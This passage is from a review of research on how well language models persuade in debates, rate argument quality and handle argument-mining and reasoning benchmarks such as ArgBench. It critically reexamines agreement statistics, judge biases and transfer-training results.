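| Mistral Medium, team | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, alone | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, alone | 9 | 12 |
| Highest-placed human | 10 | 1 |

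All nine language-model set-ups did better with readers than any human did. When debaters were ranked by formal wins, a student came first and five students were in the top ten, although the number is six in the paper's text. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models' polished arguments are not reliably logically sound.

The models' average rank fell from 5 to 8, but the drop is smaller than that conclusion suggests. Three of the nine set-ups rose. Students took all of the bottom eight places in the formal ranking, so the typical model still beat the typical student. The two rankings order 88 of the 231 possible pairs of debaters differently, compared with about 115 for two unrelated rankings.

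A formal win is also a questionable measure of logic, because it depends entirely on who concedes or retracts. A debater who repeated "the council should close the bridge" for 40 turns and ignored every reply could not lose. Each language model also judged for itself whether its own words counted as a concession. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others, and suggest comparing the results with a neutral judge's. If the models conceded more readily than the students, that alone could explain much of the drop.

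The design of the teams could have added to this. Whenever the rules allowed a concession, one agent drafted some possible concessions, and another agent chose which sentences to use. The instructions ranked conceding and retracting as the least persuasive moves, which should have discouraged agents from choosing them, but a polite partial agreement may sometimes have counted as defeat.

The formal ranking is also uncertain. Each student took part in only about five debates, so a single result could move a student several places. Mistral Medium came second when debating alone but never faced a human. The researchers ran no significance tests.

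Readers often disagreed about individual excerpts, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of only 0.188. But the overall ranking hardly changed when the researchers recalculated it separately for men and women or for readers on the left and in the centre. The readers' preference for the language models therefore seems reliable, at least when the opponents were not trained debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, faced 20 experienced debaters in 100 debates. It won 51.2% of them according to independent raters and ranked sixth of 21.

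### Persuading people and answering questions about the debate

A model might win debates without understanding them. De Wynter and Yuan (2025) tested for this in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* by having models debate and then asking models questions about the transcripts. They collected 51 debates with 984 contributions in total. In 28, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, which followed a formal set of rules for educational debate. In 10, a person debated ordinary ChatGPT, and in 13, two language models debated each other.

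About 11% of the people who debated the rule-following GPT-4 Turbo said they had changed their minds, on topics they had chosen themselves. The researchers also turned the transcripts into audio with two similar voices and played them to 15 listeners. Those who did not know that an AI was involved changed their position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% for those who knew or had been warned.

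People conceded in 10 of the 28 debates against the rule-following model, roughly three times as often as they reported changing their minds. Conceding is evidently different from being convinced, which is another reason to be careful with PERSUASIO's formal wins.

To test comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan asked five professional annotators eight questions about the transcripts, seven about each argument and a last one about who won. The annotators did not know that some of the debaters were language models. Four other models, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, then answered the same questions. The table gives the highest agreement that any of these four models reached with the annotators on each question.

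| Question | Best kappa |
|---|---|
| Does the speaker give reasons for the claim? | 0.30 |
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0.61 |
| Are they relevant? | 0.61 |
| Do they make the claim more likely? | 0.37 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 |
| Has the speaker dealt with the counterarguments? | 0.34 |
| How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 |
| Who won the debate? | 0.49 |

The annotators' agreement with one another averaged 0.86 on the first seven questions, while no model averaged more than about 0.3 across the questions. De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models persuade well but do not understand the dialogue, and that successful argument may not require understanding. In the version published in 2026, they write more cautiously that models cannot show that they understand argument quality or whether supporting premises exist.

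The lowest score is for the simplest question, whether a speaker gives any reasons at all. This is a recognition task, and fine-tuned models find the premises in student essays about as well as people do. Spoken-style debate is harder because speakers refer back to what they said several turns earlier. The models most often answered that the speaker had given no reasons or that the passage contained no argument, whereas the annotators usually found reasons. For several questions, the paper's counts combine "no argument" answers with answers that a program could not read, and Phi-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1 often ignored the required format. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from formatting errors rather than poor comprehension.

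The results were different for judging who won. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.41, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.49. A majority verdict is easier to match than a single person's, but there is no sign in these figures that GPT-4o judged the winner worse than an annotator would. GPT-4o did call far fewer debates a draw, 2% compared with the annotators' 24%. The second speaker was always a language model, and on average the models judging the debates chose it as the winner in 62% of them, compared with 37% for the annotators.

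De Wynter and Yuan also checked whether each judge's winner was the speaker to whom that judge had given more points. This was true 73% of the time for the annotators and 55% of the time for the models, which De Wynter and Yuan take as a sign that the models reason inconsistently. But a speaker can win with one decisive argument against an opponent who makes many fair ones, and even the annotators' choices failed this check more than a quarter of the time. Phi-3.5 passed it 71% of the time, nearly as often as the annotators, although its agreement with them was no better than chance on three of the questions.

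Models also differ from people in what they find persuasive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compares models' judgements of whether an argument would change someone's mind with the actual outcomes. Every model reached only slight agreement with these outcomes. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and overlap in topic, and less to novelty and emotional appeal. A model that favours credible, on-topic arguments may predict persuasion poorly but still judge logic reasonably well.

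De Wynter and Yuan's study found a gap between persuasion and comprehension, but it tested them on different models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 debated, while other models answered the comprehension questions, because the researchers wanted to avoid judges that favoured their own writing. No single model both persuaded people and failed the questions. To find out whether a model can persuade people without following the debate, researchers would have to ask the debating model about its own debates.

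## Rating how good an argument is

Two arguments can have the same parts, joined in the same way, and still differ greatly in quality. Suppose two residents write to the council about the old bridge.

- "The council should close the old bridge, because inspectors found cracks in two of its piers."
- "The council should close the old bridge, because a school bus will be on it when it falls."

A program that recognises arguments should label both letters identically, with one claim, one premise and a support link between them. The council can't tell from these labels which letter deserves more attention. The letter about cracks reports a finding that other engineers can check. The letter about the school bus assumes that the bridge will fall, which its writer needs to show. It may still persuade more people, so which letter is better depends on whether "better" means better supported or more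 persuasive.

### Three meanings of "good"

*Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the taxonomy that researchers use most often, which is based on theories of argument going back to Aristotle. Its three main dimensions are cogency (logic), effectiveness (rhetoric) and reasonableness (dialectic). The table shows how the narrower dimensions under each of these apply to the two letters.

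| Dimension | Question | Cracks letter | School bus letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cogency* | | | |
| Local acceptability | Is the premise worth believing? | Yes, unless the engineer is right | No, nobody knows that the bridge will fall |
| Local relevance | Does the premise bear on the claim? | Yes | Yes |
| Local sufficiency | Is it enough to draw the conclusion? | Doubtful, the depth is unknown | Yes, if it were true |
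| *Effectiveness* | | | |
| Credibility | Does the writer seem trustworthy? | Cites inspectors | Cites nobody |
| Emotional appeal | Does it make readers receptive? | A little | Strongly |
| Clarity | Is the language plain and unambiguous? | Yes | Yes |
| Appropriateness | Does the tone suit the issue? | Yes | Some would call it alarmist |
| Arrangement | Do the parts come in a good order? | Yes | Yes |
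| *Reasonableness* | | | |
| Global acceptability | Would the whole audience accept arguing this way? | Yes | Probably not |
| Global relevance | Does it help settle the matter? | Yes, it gives people something to check | Hardly |
| Global sufficiency | Does it answer the objections? | No | No |

Each argument gets 15 ratings, including one for each of the three main dimensions and one for overall quality. The "local" dimensions concern a single argument and its premises, while the "global" ones concern its place in a discussion. If the cracks were deep enough, the cracks letter could be locally sufficient but still fail globally because it does not address the engineer's reply.

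The philosopher Chaïm Perelman and a co-author asked whether a strong argument is one that wins over its audience or one that ought to. The taxonomy rates these separately, as effectiveness and cogency, but in practice they affect each other. Unclear language, for example, can hide a gap in the logic and also make the speaker seem less competent.

### Scores, choices, rankings and changed minds

In absolute rating, people score each argument on its own, say from 1 to 3. This can show that every argument in a set is bad, and it suits the taxonomy because a judge can score each dimension separately. But people use such scales very differently. Three experts rated 304 arguments from a debate website this way, and students and paid online workers later rated the same ones. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement within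 each group using Krippendorff's alpha.

| Raters | Cogency | Effectiveness | Reasonableness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Students | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Online workers | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| All three groups together | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Even the experts, who had developed the taxonomy themselves, agreed with each other much less than people who label claims and premises usually do. Logic was no easier to rate than persuasion for the students or the online workers.

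Averaging hides much of this disagreement because individual quirks partly cancel out. In Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues' *Argumentation Quality Assessment* (2017), the average of ten online workers' ratings agreed with the average of the three experts' at 0.43 for overall quality, but at −0.17, which is worse than chance, for global sufficiency. To judge global sufficiency, which is whether an argument has answered the objections to it, a rater has to think of the objections. About 4% of the workers' ratings were "cannot judge", most often on this dimension. When the researchers split the workers into two groups of five, one group agreed with the experts on cogency at 0.38 and the other at 0.05, so an average of five people is an unreliable standard for judging a model.

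Wachsmuth points out in the lecture slides *Assessment of the Quality of Argumentation* that people find it easier to choose the better of two arguments than to score each one. In one pair, both arguments supported the view that advancing the common good is better than pursuing personal aims. One listed people who are honoured for advancing the common good, such as Thomas Edison and Martin Luther King, and the other was that it is better to give than to receive. People found the first argument more convincing, calling it more credible and better thought through.

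*Argumentation Quality Assessment* compared 736 such choices with the experts' separate ratings using Kendall's tau, a correlation that is 1 when two methods order every pair alike and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Of the 15 dimensions, tau was highest for overall quality (0.64) and lowest for emotional appeal (0.38). The two methods therefore measure much the same thing, though a choice between two arguments cannot show that both are poor.

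People do not always agree much, even on the easier question of which of two arguments is more persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people gave the same answer 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates chose which of two legal arguments was more likely to persuade a judge, and agreed on 100 of 180 pairs (56%).

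The Bradley–Terry model turns many choices into a ranking by giving each argument a strength γ. The probability that argument i beats argument j is γᵢ ÷ (γᵢ + γⱼ). If the cracks letter beats the school bus letter two times in three, and the school bus letter beats a letter about the green paint two times in three, their strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The cracks letter should then beat the paint letter four times in five, even if nobody has compared them.

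This saves a lot of work. The *Webis Argument Quality Corpus 2020* (2020) ranks 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from about 42,000 pairwise choices, or roughly 14,000 for each of the three main dimensions, which is about a third of the possible pairs within topics. A ranking can also be steadier than the choices behind it, as it was when Robinson and colleagues ranked debaters by readers' opinions. But the model assumes that a single number captures each argument's strength, which fits poorly when groups of readers disagree, as when parents love a letter that engineers despise.

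The most direct measure of persuasion is whether someone changed their mind. On the forum ChangeMyView, the person who wrote the post judges whether a reply changed theirs. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. Both replies in a pair answer the same post, but only one changed the poster's mind. Each post has only one judge, so agreement between judges can't be calculated. The poster might also have been persuaded by a bad argument, or unmoved by a reply that would have persuaded someone else.

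### How language models do as raters

Early results were mixed. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Mirzakhmedova and colleagues in which GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 assessed some aspects of quality effectively, and a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5 ranked arguments worse than programs trained for the task. In another 2024 study, Rescala and colleagues gave models the exchanges from debates and asked who had won.

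Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024), in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*, were optimistic about language models. They argued that the models have been trained on text from almost every setting in which people argue, but have not learned which standard matters in a given one. They proposed systematically teaching models the theories of argument and the circumstances of each case, instead of training them on one dataset at a time.

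A year later, *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) tested 23 models on 631 opening speeches for debates, each about 600 words long. Expert debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and computer programs wrote or assembled the rest. Fifteen people had scored every speech from 1 to 5 for how well it opened the case. When the researchers replaced one person in each pair of human raters with a model, agreement did not fall for the best models, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people slightly better than people agreed with one another.

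Bigger models were not always better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently badly, but Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion did better than GPT-4o on this measure. The researchers also compared each model's scores with the average of the 15 human scores, which is less noisy because it uses every speech. Larger models did better by this comparison, though OpenAI's reasoning model o3 still did poorly.

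Ocampo and colleagues had 12 open models make the same choices that people had made for the Webis corpus. The best, Llama with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer ("A", "B" or "tie") as the human judge on 52.9% of pairs. The researchers report a kappa of 0.493, which they call moderate agreement with people. But they also report a kappa of 0.286 for random guessing and over 0.41 for always answering "A". Both should be about 0 on the usual definition of kappa, so 0.493 cannot be compared with other studies' figures.

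We can estimate the usual kappa from the other results. People chose A for about 47% of pairs, B for 40% and a tie for 13%. If Llama gave the three answers in the same proportions, it would match people by chance on about 40% of pairs (0.47² + 0.40² + 0.13²). Its kappa would then be (0.53 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 0.22, which counts as only fair agreement.

The score is hard to interpret because only one person judged each pair, and two people might agree no more often than Llama and that person did. The rankings are more informative because they pool many choices. The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between some of the models' rankings and the human one, averaged over the three main dimensions, under three kinds of prompt.

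| Model | Instruction only | With three solved examples | With definitions of the narrower dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Olmo2 32B | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Llama 8B | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 22B | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Always answering "A" | 0.12 | | |

The definitions in the prompt instructed the model to consider questions such as which argument's premises were more acceptable, then give only its final choice. They hardly helped the large models and made Llama 8B much worse. This is weak evidence against the 2024 proposal to teach models the theory, because Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues had in mind training that goes well beyond a prompt.

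*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that agreement varied greatly, even within single studies. It was higher when the model had a detailed marking guide and sample essays. In *Leveraging Small LLMs for Argument Mining in Education*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had small models label parts of school essays as ineffective, adequate or effective. Prompted with examples, the models did about as well as an older trained program, but a fine-tuned Llama with eight billion parameters beat that program by 18 points at dividing the essays into parts.

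Newer models did better at some tasks. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, the model judge agreed 72% of the time with most people's choice of the more persuasive argument. In the study of legal arguments, several models wrote arguments and others judged them. The two law graduates and the model judges ranked GPT-5.1 as the most persuasive writer, but the model judges also responded to some features that the graduates did not seem to find important.

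Predicting whether a particular person would change their mind remained very hard. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tested eight models, whose kappa scores ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. They were wrong on 41% to 46% of replies, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with the posters. Ocampo and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5 72B's ranking correlated at 0.82 with Llama 70B's but only 0.47 with the human ranking. Agreement among several models may therefore look like independent confirmation when it reflects shared preferences.

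### What pulls the ratings off course

Some models favour an argument because of its position. Mistral 22B and Olmo2 7B chose argument B more often than A whatever the prompt, and their rankings were useless. Mistral still gave the same answer as people on 43% of pairs, since people preferred B 40% of the time. People may also have favoured the argument they read first, since they picked A more often than B, but the better arguments may have tended to come first.

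Ocampo and colleagues asked every question three times and took the most common answer, which reduces random variation but does not correct a steady preference for B. They describe the models as stable because at most 7.75% of pairs got three different answers. With solved examples, however, Mistral 22B gave the same answer all three times on only 35% of pairs. Llama 8B never changed an answer, but its rankings were still poor. They could have addressed the preference for B more directly by showing each pair in both orders and keeping only the pairs where the model picked the same argument both times.

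Length is another suspected distortion. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues describe it as having "questionable power" to predict quality, and some dataset builders control for it. On ChangeMyView, longer replies persuaded more posters, and models judged them more persuasive. The effect was slightly stronger for posters (odds ratio 1.46) than for models (1.36), so the models did not overvalue long replies compared with people in this test. An odds ratio above 1 means a feature makes success more likely. Some preference for length can be legitimate, since a long reply may contain more reasons.

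The longer the original post, the less often the models judged that a reply would change the poster's mind. This effect was over three times as strong in the models as in people. The models may be treating a long post as a sign that the poster holds the opinion firmly.

Fluent writing can also raise a score. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches and gave them to the strongest model judge from each of five families. All five rated them above the expert debaters' speeches. Models may favour text from their own family, but Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 also preferred GPT-4.1's speeches, possibly because of their style. The debaters' speeches were transcripts of recordings, whereas GPT-4.1's had tidy paragraphs, an opening, three arguments and a summary. When the researchers analysed Llama's explanations, GPT-4.1's speeches came out as the clearest and most coherent. No people rated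 GPT-4.1's speeches, so we don't know whether a human audience would have agreed.

The stronger judges also scored some speeches more harshly than people did. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4 out of 5, as people did. But it gave speeches by GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. A school that used such a model to set a pass mark would fail many essays that human markers would pass, even if the model ranked them in the right order. By contrast, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters had a better kappa than the 70-billion version because the spread of its scores was closer to people's, but it ranked the speeches less accurately.

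Sternlicht and colleagues tested two ways to improve model judges. When the judge wrote a sentence or two of justification before its score, most of the larger models improved slightly and some smaller ones got worse. Combining the scores of three weak judges raised their correlation with the human averages by about five points, but combining strong judges had no effect.

A judge may also prefer arguments for the side it already favours. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeats experiments on motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion. Models rated strong and weak arguments for and against oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a proposed US immigration law. A fair judge should rate strong arguments above weak ones on either side. Only o3-mini and a small Mistral model partly did so on drilling, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash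 did on the DREAM Act.

This shows that the models' ratings often failed to match the arguments' strength, but not that political leanings were the cause. The models might have rated strength by a different standard from the original researchers, or rated it inconsistently. A cleaner test would give a model equivalent arguments for opposite sides, such as an appeal to cost in favour of a law and another against it, and measure whether its ratings differed.

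Models also tend to agree with whoever is talking to them (sycophancy). *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* tests a related effect by having the model either play the poster and decide whether a reply has changed "its own" view, or act as an observer and predict whether the reply changed the poster's view. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's errors as percentages of all replies.

| Role | Accepted a reply that had failed | Rejected a reply that had worked | Correct |
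|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 37.6 | 8.0 | 54.4 |
| Observer | 8.6 | 38.2 | 53.2 |

When their role was changed to observer, all eight models went from giving in too easily to rejecting far too many arguments, and their accuracy hardly changed. A model's willingness to be persuaded evidently depends on how the question addresses it, so users cannot treat its concession as a judgement of the argument's quality. Similarly, models in Shen and colleagues' experiment often abandoned correct answers after a few fallacious replies. To find out whether a model has been convinced or merely worn down, a tester could ask another copy, which has not taken part in the conversation, to judge the same argument.

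### What a match with the average shows

Suppose 65 of every 100 readers prefer the school bus letter and 35 prefer the cracks letter. Two random readers would agree about 55% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). A model that always chose the more popular letter would agree with a random reader 65% of the time and with the majority every time. It would match the human verdict better than most people do, even if it failed to detect that the school bus letter assumes the bridge will fall.

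*STATe-of-Thoughts* reports similar numbers. Two people agreed 56% of the time. On average, 65% of people sided with the majority, while the model did so 72% of the time. The researchers also removed one person at a time, and in 84% of these comparisons the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person had. This is good evidence that the model can predict what readers will like, but not that it can tell whether they are right to like it.

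That knowledge may also be limited to one audience. Romberg and colleagues calculated that a model that perfectly predicted the experts' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 3, would differ from the students' averages by 0.69 points on average and from the online workers' by 0.43. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues cite two studies in which readers' personalities or political and religious views often mattered more to persuasion than the language of the argument. A model that receives only the text of the letters is not given this information about their readers.

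Some raters disagree because they are careless or misunderstand the question, not because their tastes differ. Romberg and colleagues did not separate such errors from honest differences, so an average could be more accurate than the individual ratings on a question about logic but only blend tastes on a question about emotional appeal. Model judges do best where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), which tested chatbot replies instead of arguments, all five human judges agreed on about a quarter of the items. On those items, the model judge's agreement with them was 0.93 on a two-way question and 0.63 on a graded scale, and it was lower where people were divided. Reporting scores separately for agreed and disputed items would show how much of a model's error comes from cases with no settled answer, although people can also agree because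 they all like the same fluent prose.

To find out whether a model judges arguments or predicts how readers will react, testers need cases where the better argument persuades fewer readers. Ocampo and colleagues had people and models judge logic, rhetoric and dialectic separately, but Llama 70B matched people's judgments almost equally often on all three (53.0%, 52.8% and 53.0%). That would happen if it judged each dimension equally well, or if the model and the human judges each based all three judgments on one general impression of the argument. Pairs like the two letters would help to distinguish these explanations. A model that can tell the dimensions apart should prefer the cracks letter for its logic while predicting that the school bus letter will persuade more readers.

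## Whether the abilities rise together across models and under training

Most studies test one ability at a time, often on different models, so their results cannot show whether a model that is better at finding arguments is also better at reasoning about them. ArgBench, a benchmark by Ajjour and colleagues, tests the same models on 46 tasks in five groups: mining, perspective (mostly judging the stance or topic of an argument), quality, reasoning, and generation (writing arguments or parts of them).

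Ajjour and colleagues tested ten open models and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. With four solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 scored highest in every group of tasks, with average macro F1 scores of 0.597 on mining, 0.560 on reasoning and 0.477 on quality. These scores don't show that GPT-4.1 mines better than it reasons, because the groups differ in how many labels a model must choose between, and so in how well it could score by guessing.

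### Eleven models on the same tasks

The table gives the scores without solved examples. The bottom row is an estimate of the score from random guessing, assuming that every label in a task is equally common and that a guesser never marks a span of text exactly right.

| Model | Mining | Reasoning | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.536 | 0.556 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.490 | 0.524 | 0.419 |
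| Mistral 22B | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.335 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.427 | 0.395 | 0.332 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.415 | 0.484 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.388 | 0.387 | 0.377 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.385 | 0.356 | 0.360 |
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.378 | 0.336 | 0.332 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.352 | 0.292 | 0.373 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.306 | 0.226 | 0.383 |
| Random guessing | about 0.31 | about 0.24 | about 0.41 |

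Ajjour and colleagues do not correlate the groups with one another, but the correlations can be calculated from the eleven rows above. Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the points for all the models lie on one rising line and 0 when there is no linear trend, is 0.92 between mining and reasoning and 0.51 between mining and quality. On the face of it, recognition and reasoning rise together, and the ability to rate arguments is more separate.

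The two DeepSeek rows account for much of that contrast. The smaller DeepSeek model scored almost exactly at chance in all three groups, probably because of how Ajjour and colleagues ran the test. They allowed only 32 tokens (words or parts of words) for an answer to a classification question and gave a random label to any answer they could not read. DeepSeek-R1 models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they would usually have run out of tokens first. A model that guesses ranks at the bottom for mining and reasoning but above most of the others for quality. Without the two rows, the correlation with mining is 0.86 for reasoning and 0.78 for quality, so the two barely differ.

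The quality scores are a poor basis for comparison. Only GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B scored above the level estimated for guessing, and some models scored below it because they favoured one label. Mistral 22B, for example, called the first argument of a pair "better" in 89% of 3,000 cases. Quality is also hard to score because people disagree about it.

The link between mining and reasoning depends heavily on the two strongest models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. If they are also left out, the correlation falls to 0.35 across the remaining seven models, a value that could easily arise by chance with so few models. Mistral 22B came third on mining but eighth on reasoning, while Qwen3 32B came fifth on mining and third on reasoning.

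Model size is a likely common cause of higher mining and reasoning scores. In the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the larger model beat the smaller one on both. Larger models usually know more and follow instructions better, which would raise both scores even if neither ability depended on the other. Reasoning also correlates with perspective at 0.86, nearly as strongly as with mining, although judging stance is not usually considered a foundation for reasoning. A general improvement across all kinds of labelling would produce this pattern.

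### What the reasoning group contains

Four of the five tasks in ArgBench's reasoning group test whether a model can recognise a type of argument. The model decides whether a comment attacks a person instead of a claim (an ad hominem attack), names the fallacy in a sentence, marks fallacies in political debates, or names the pattern an argument follows. Only the fifth involves something the writer left out, because the model has to pick the right warrant from a pair. ArgBench classes tasks in which a model writes the warrant itself as generation. A correlation between mining and the reasoning group is therefore largely a correlation between two sets of labelling tasks.

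Studies differ on which tasks count as recognising arguments and which count as reasoning. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* describes labelling the relation between statements as a suitable test of a model's reasoning abilities, whereas Ajjour and colleagues count the same kind of task as argument mining. Anyone comparing "reasoning" scores across papers therefore needs to check what the model had to do.

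The open models did well on the warrant task. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.865 without examples and 0.908 with four, and Qwen3 32B scored 0.850 and 0.876. Both did better than the average person on these items, and Llama's best score matched that of people trained in reasoning. Neither model was fine-tuned for the task, though both may have seen the items in training.

### When written steps lowered the score

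Asking GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its reasoning score from 0.556 to 0.465, while its mining score barely changed, from 0.536 to 0.542. Reasoning scores also dropped in several open models. Ajjour and colleagues take this as a sign that step-by-step techniques do not adequately capture the patterns and gaps in arguments.

The paper's error analysis gives more mundane reasons. It covers Mistral 22B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, but not GPT-4.1. Prompts that asked for steps had a higher limit of 300 tokens for classification answers. Qwen3 32B reached the limit before answering on 78% of the reasoning items and was assigned a random label for each. In one case it considered the correct answer, "appeal to emotion", but reached the limit while considering another fallacy. Llama sometimes ignored the required format or invented labels. Its score on the warrant task fell from 0.865 to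 0.549, close to guessing, while its score on ad hominem attacks stayed at about 0.86. Worse reasoning would probably not have caused such a selective drop.

The researchers also blame difficulty with emotional language. In one of their examples, a speaker insists that there must be objective right and wrong, since otherwise nobody could condemn torturing babies for fun. The official label is "appeal to emotion". Llama answered "false dilemma", explaining that the speaker ignores other accounts of morality, and many philosophy teachers would accept that answer.

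Nobody has published a similar check of GPT-4.1's answers, so the cause of its drop is unknown. If the 300-token limit applied to it too, some of its answers may also have been cut short.

Other prompt changes also affected the two scores differently. Adding four solved examples to the prompt raised Mistral 22B's reasoning score from 0.345 to 0.463 but lowered its mining score from 0.431 to 0.400. The model itself had not changed, so at least one of the scores depended on how well the prompt suited the task as well as on the model's ability.

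### Whether recognition has to come first

Critical thinking textbooks usually teach students to identify an argument, then reconstruct it, then evaluate it. Ryu and colleagues adopt this order for language models. De Wynter and Yuan make the stronger claim that a model's judgements about arguments cannot be trusted if it fails to recognise them.

*Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025), a progress report on training open models to analyse arguments, builds a similar order into its method. It lists exercises, such as marking the premises in a text, mapping the argument and writing it out as a logical proof, and charts which exercises prepare a model for which others. The training programme then chooses exercises according to how well the model does on the earlier ones. This makes sense as teaching, especially as the untrained models scored zero on some tasks, but the report assumes the order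 without testing it.

ArgBench seems to contain a counterexample to the idea that a model must be able to recognise arguments before it can judge them. Without task-specific training, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.212 at dividing informal web texts into argumentative and other passages, but 0.867 at spotting ad hominem attacks.

GPT-4.1's score of 0.212 is a poor measure of recognition, though, because Ajjour and colleagues counted a passage as found only if its boundaries exactly matched the annotators'. Even the best model they fine-tuned on these texts scored only 0.270. Pirozelli and colleagues' GPT system also scored poorly on student essays until near-matches were counted, so GPT-4.1 may well have found most of the arguments in the web texts.

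Exact matching lowers reasoning scores just as sharply. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.514 when it had to name the fallacy in a given sentence, but 0.079 when it had to mark fallacies in political debates with exact boundaries. The debates are harder texts, which explains some of the gap, but much of the low score comes from exact matching, since the model can often name fallacies.

The ad hominem task also requires little recognition. Suppose a resident writes, "The engineer is a drunk who failed his exams, so ignore what he says about the plaster." A reader can see the personal attack without working out which part is the claim or how the premises connect. If a model scores 0.867 on this task but misses argument boundaries, the result therefore shows only that it can make some judgements without marking exact boundaries, which nobody seems to dispute.

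A fair test would use the same arguments for both abilities. A model would identify each argument's claim and premises, with some leeway on where they begin and end, and then judge whether the premises support the claim. If its judgements were equally accurate whether or not it had identified these parts correctly, recognition would not be a precondition for reasoning about arguments. ArgBench does not allow this comparison because its mining and reasoning tasks use different texts.

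Even careful human readers do not always follow the textbook order, since they may need the warrant before they can recognise a premise such as sentence 2 of the bridge passage. The Argunauts exercises also allow for this. Some go from an annotated text to a reconstruction, but one gives the model a finished argument map and asks it to annotate the text.

### Training on one skill and testing on another

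If reasoning builds on recognition, training a model on recognition should improve its reasoning. To look for such effects, Ajjour and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 22B on all the tasks in one group, then on a single target task, and compared the result with fine-tuning on the target task alone. The table shows the scores on four of the five targets.

| Training before the target task | Dividing web texts | Rating arguments | Spotting ad hominem | Writing counterarguments |
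|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.554 | 0.912 | 0.825 |
| Mining | 0.194 | 0.552 | 0.908 | 0.803 |
| Perspective | 0.183 | 0.540 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
| Quality | 0.118 | 0.540 | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Reasoning | 0.097 | 0.534 | 0.909 | 0.800 |
| Generation | 0.058 | 0.544 | 0.906 | 0.799 |

Training on mining first prepared models best for rating arguments and writing counterarguments, and for spotting ad hominem attacks it was only 0.001 behind training on reasoning. Ajjour and colleagues conclude that mining is the best training skill for four of their five targets. It was the worst preparation for the fifth, judging how similar two arguments are.

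The advantages are tiny. The rating test has 1,000 items, so a score near 0.54 could shift by about 0.03 in either direction by chance, and the scores in the column, apart from the top row, span only 0.018. The researchers also appear to have run each combination only once.

No prior training worked better than training directly on the target task. Even training on mining made the model worse at dividing web texts, which is itself a mining task. This may be because the researchers adjusted the same small set of added parameters throughout, so what the model learned from the earlier tasks may have interfered with the last one. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that recognition helps reasoning, but it would have missed any benefit that this way of training erased.

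In another experiment, Ajjour and colleagues trained eight models on every task except the one they were tested on. All eight were worse at dividing web texts than models trained directly on that task, but four were better than directly trained models at rating arguments. Mistral 22B scored 0.890 on ad hominem attacks, against 0.912 after direct training and 0.522 with neither kind of training.

This large gain came after practice on tasks that were somewhat related to the one tested. Two of them use posts from the same ad hominem dataset, and the fallacy tasks teach the same concept. Four solved examples alone had already raised Mistral's score to 0.815, so much of what it needed to learn was probably what the question meant. Broad transfer between tasks would have been surprising, since the small models tested by Feger and colleagues often failed to carry even a single task from one dataset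 to another.

### General training in argument analysis

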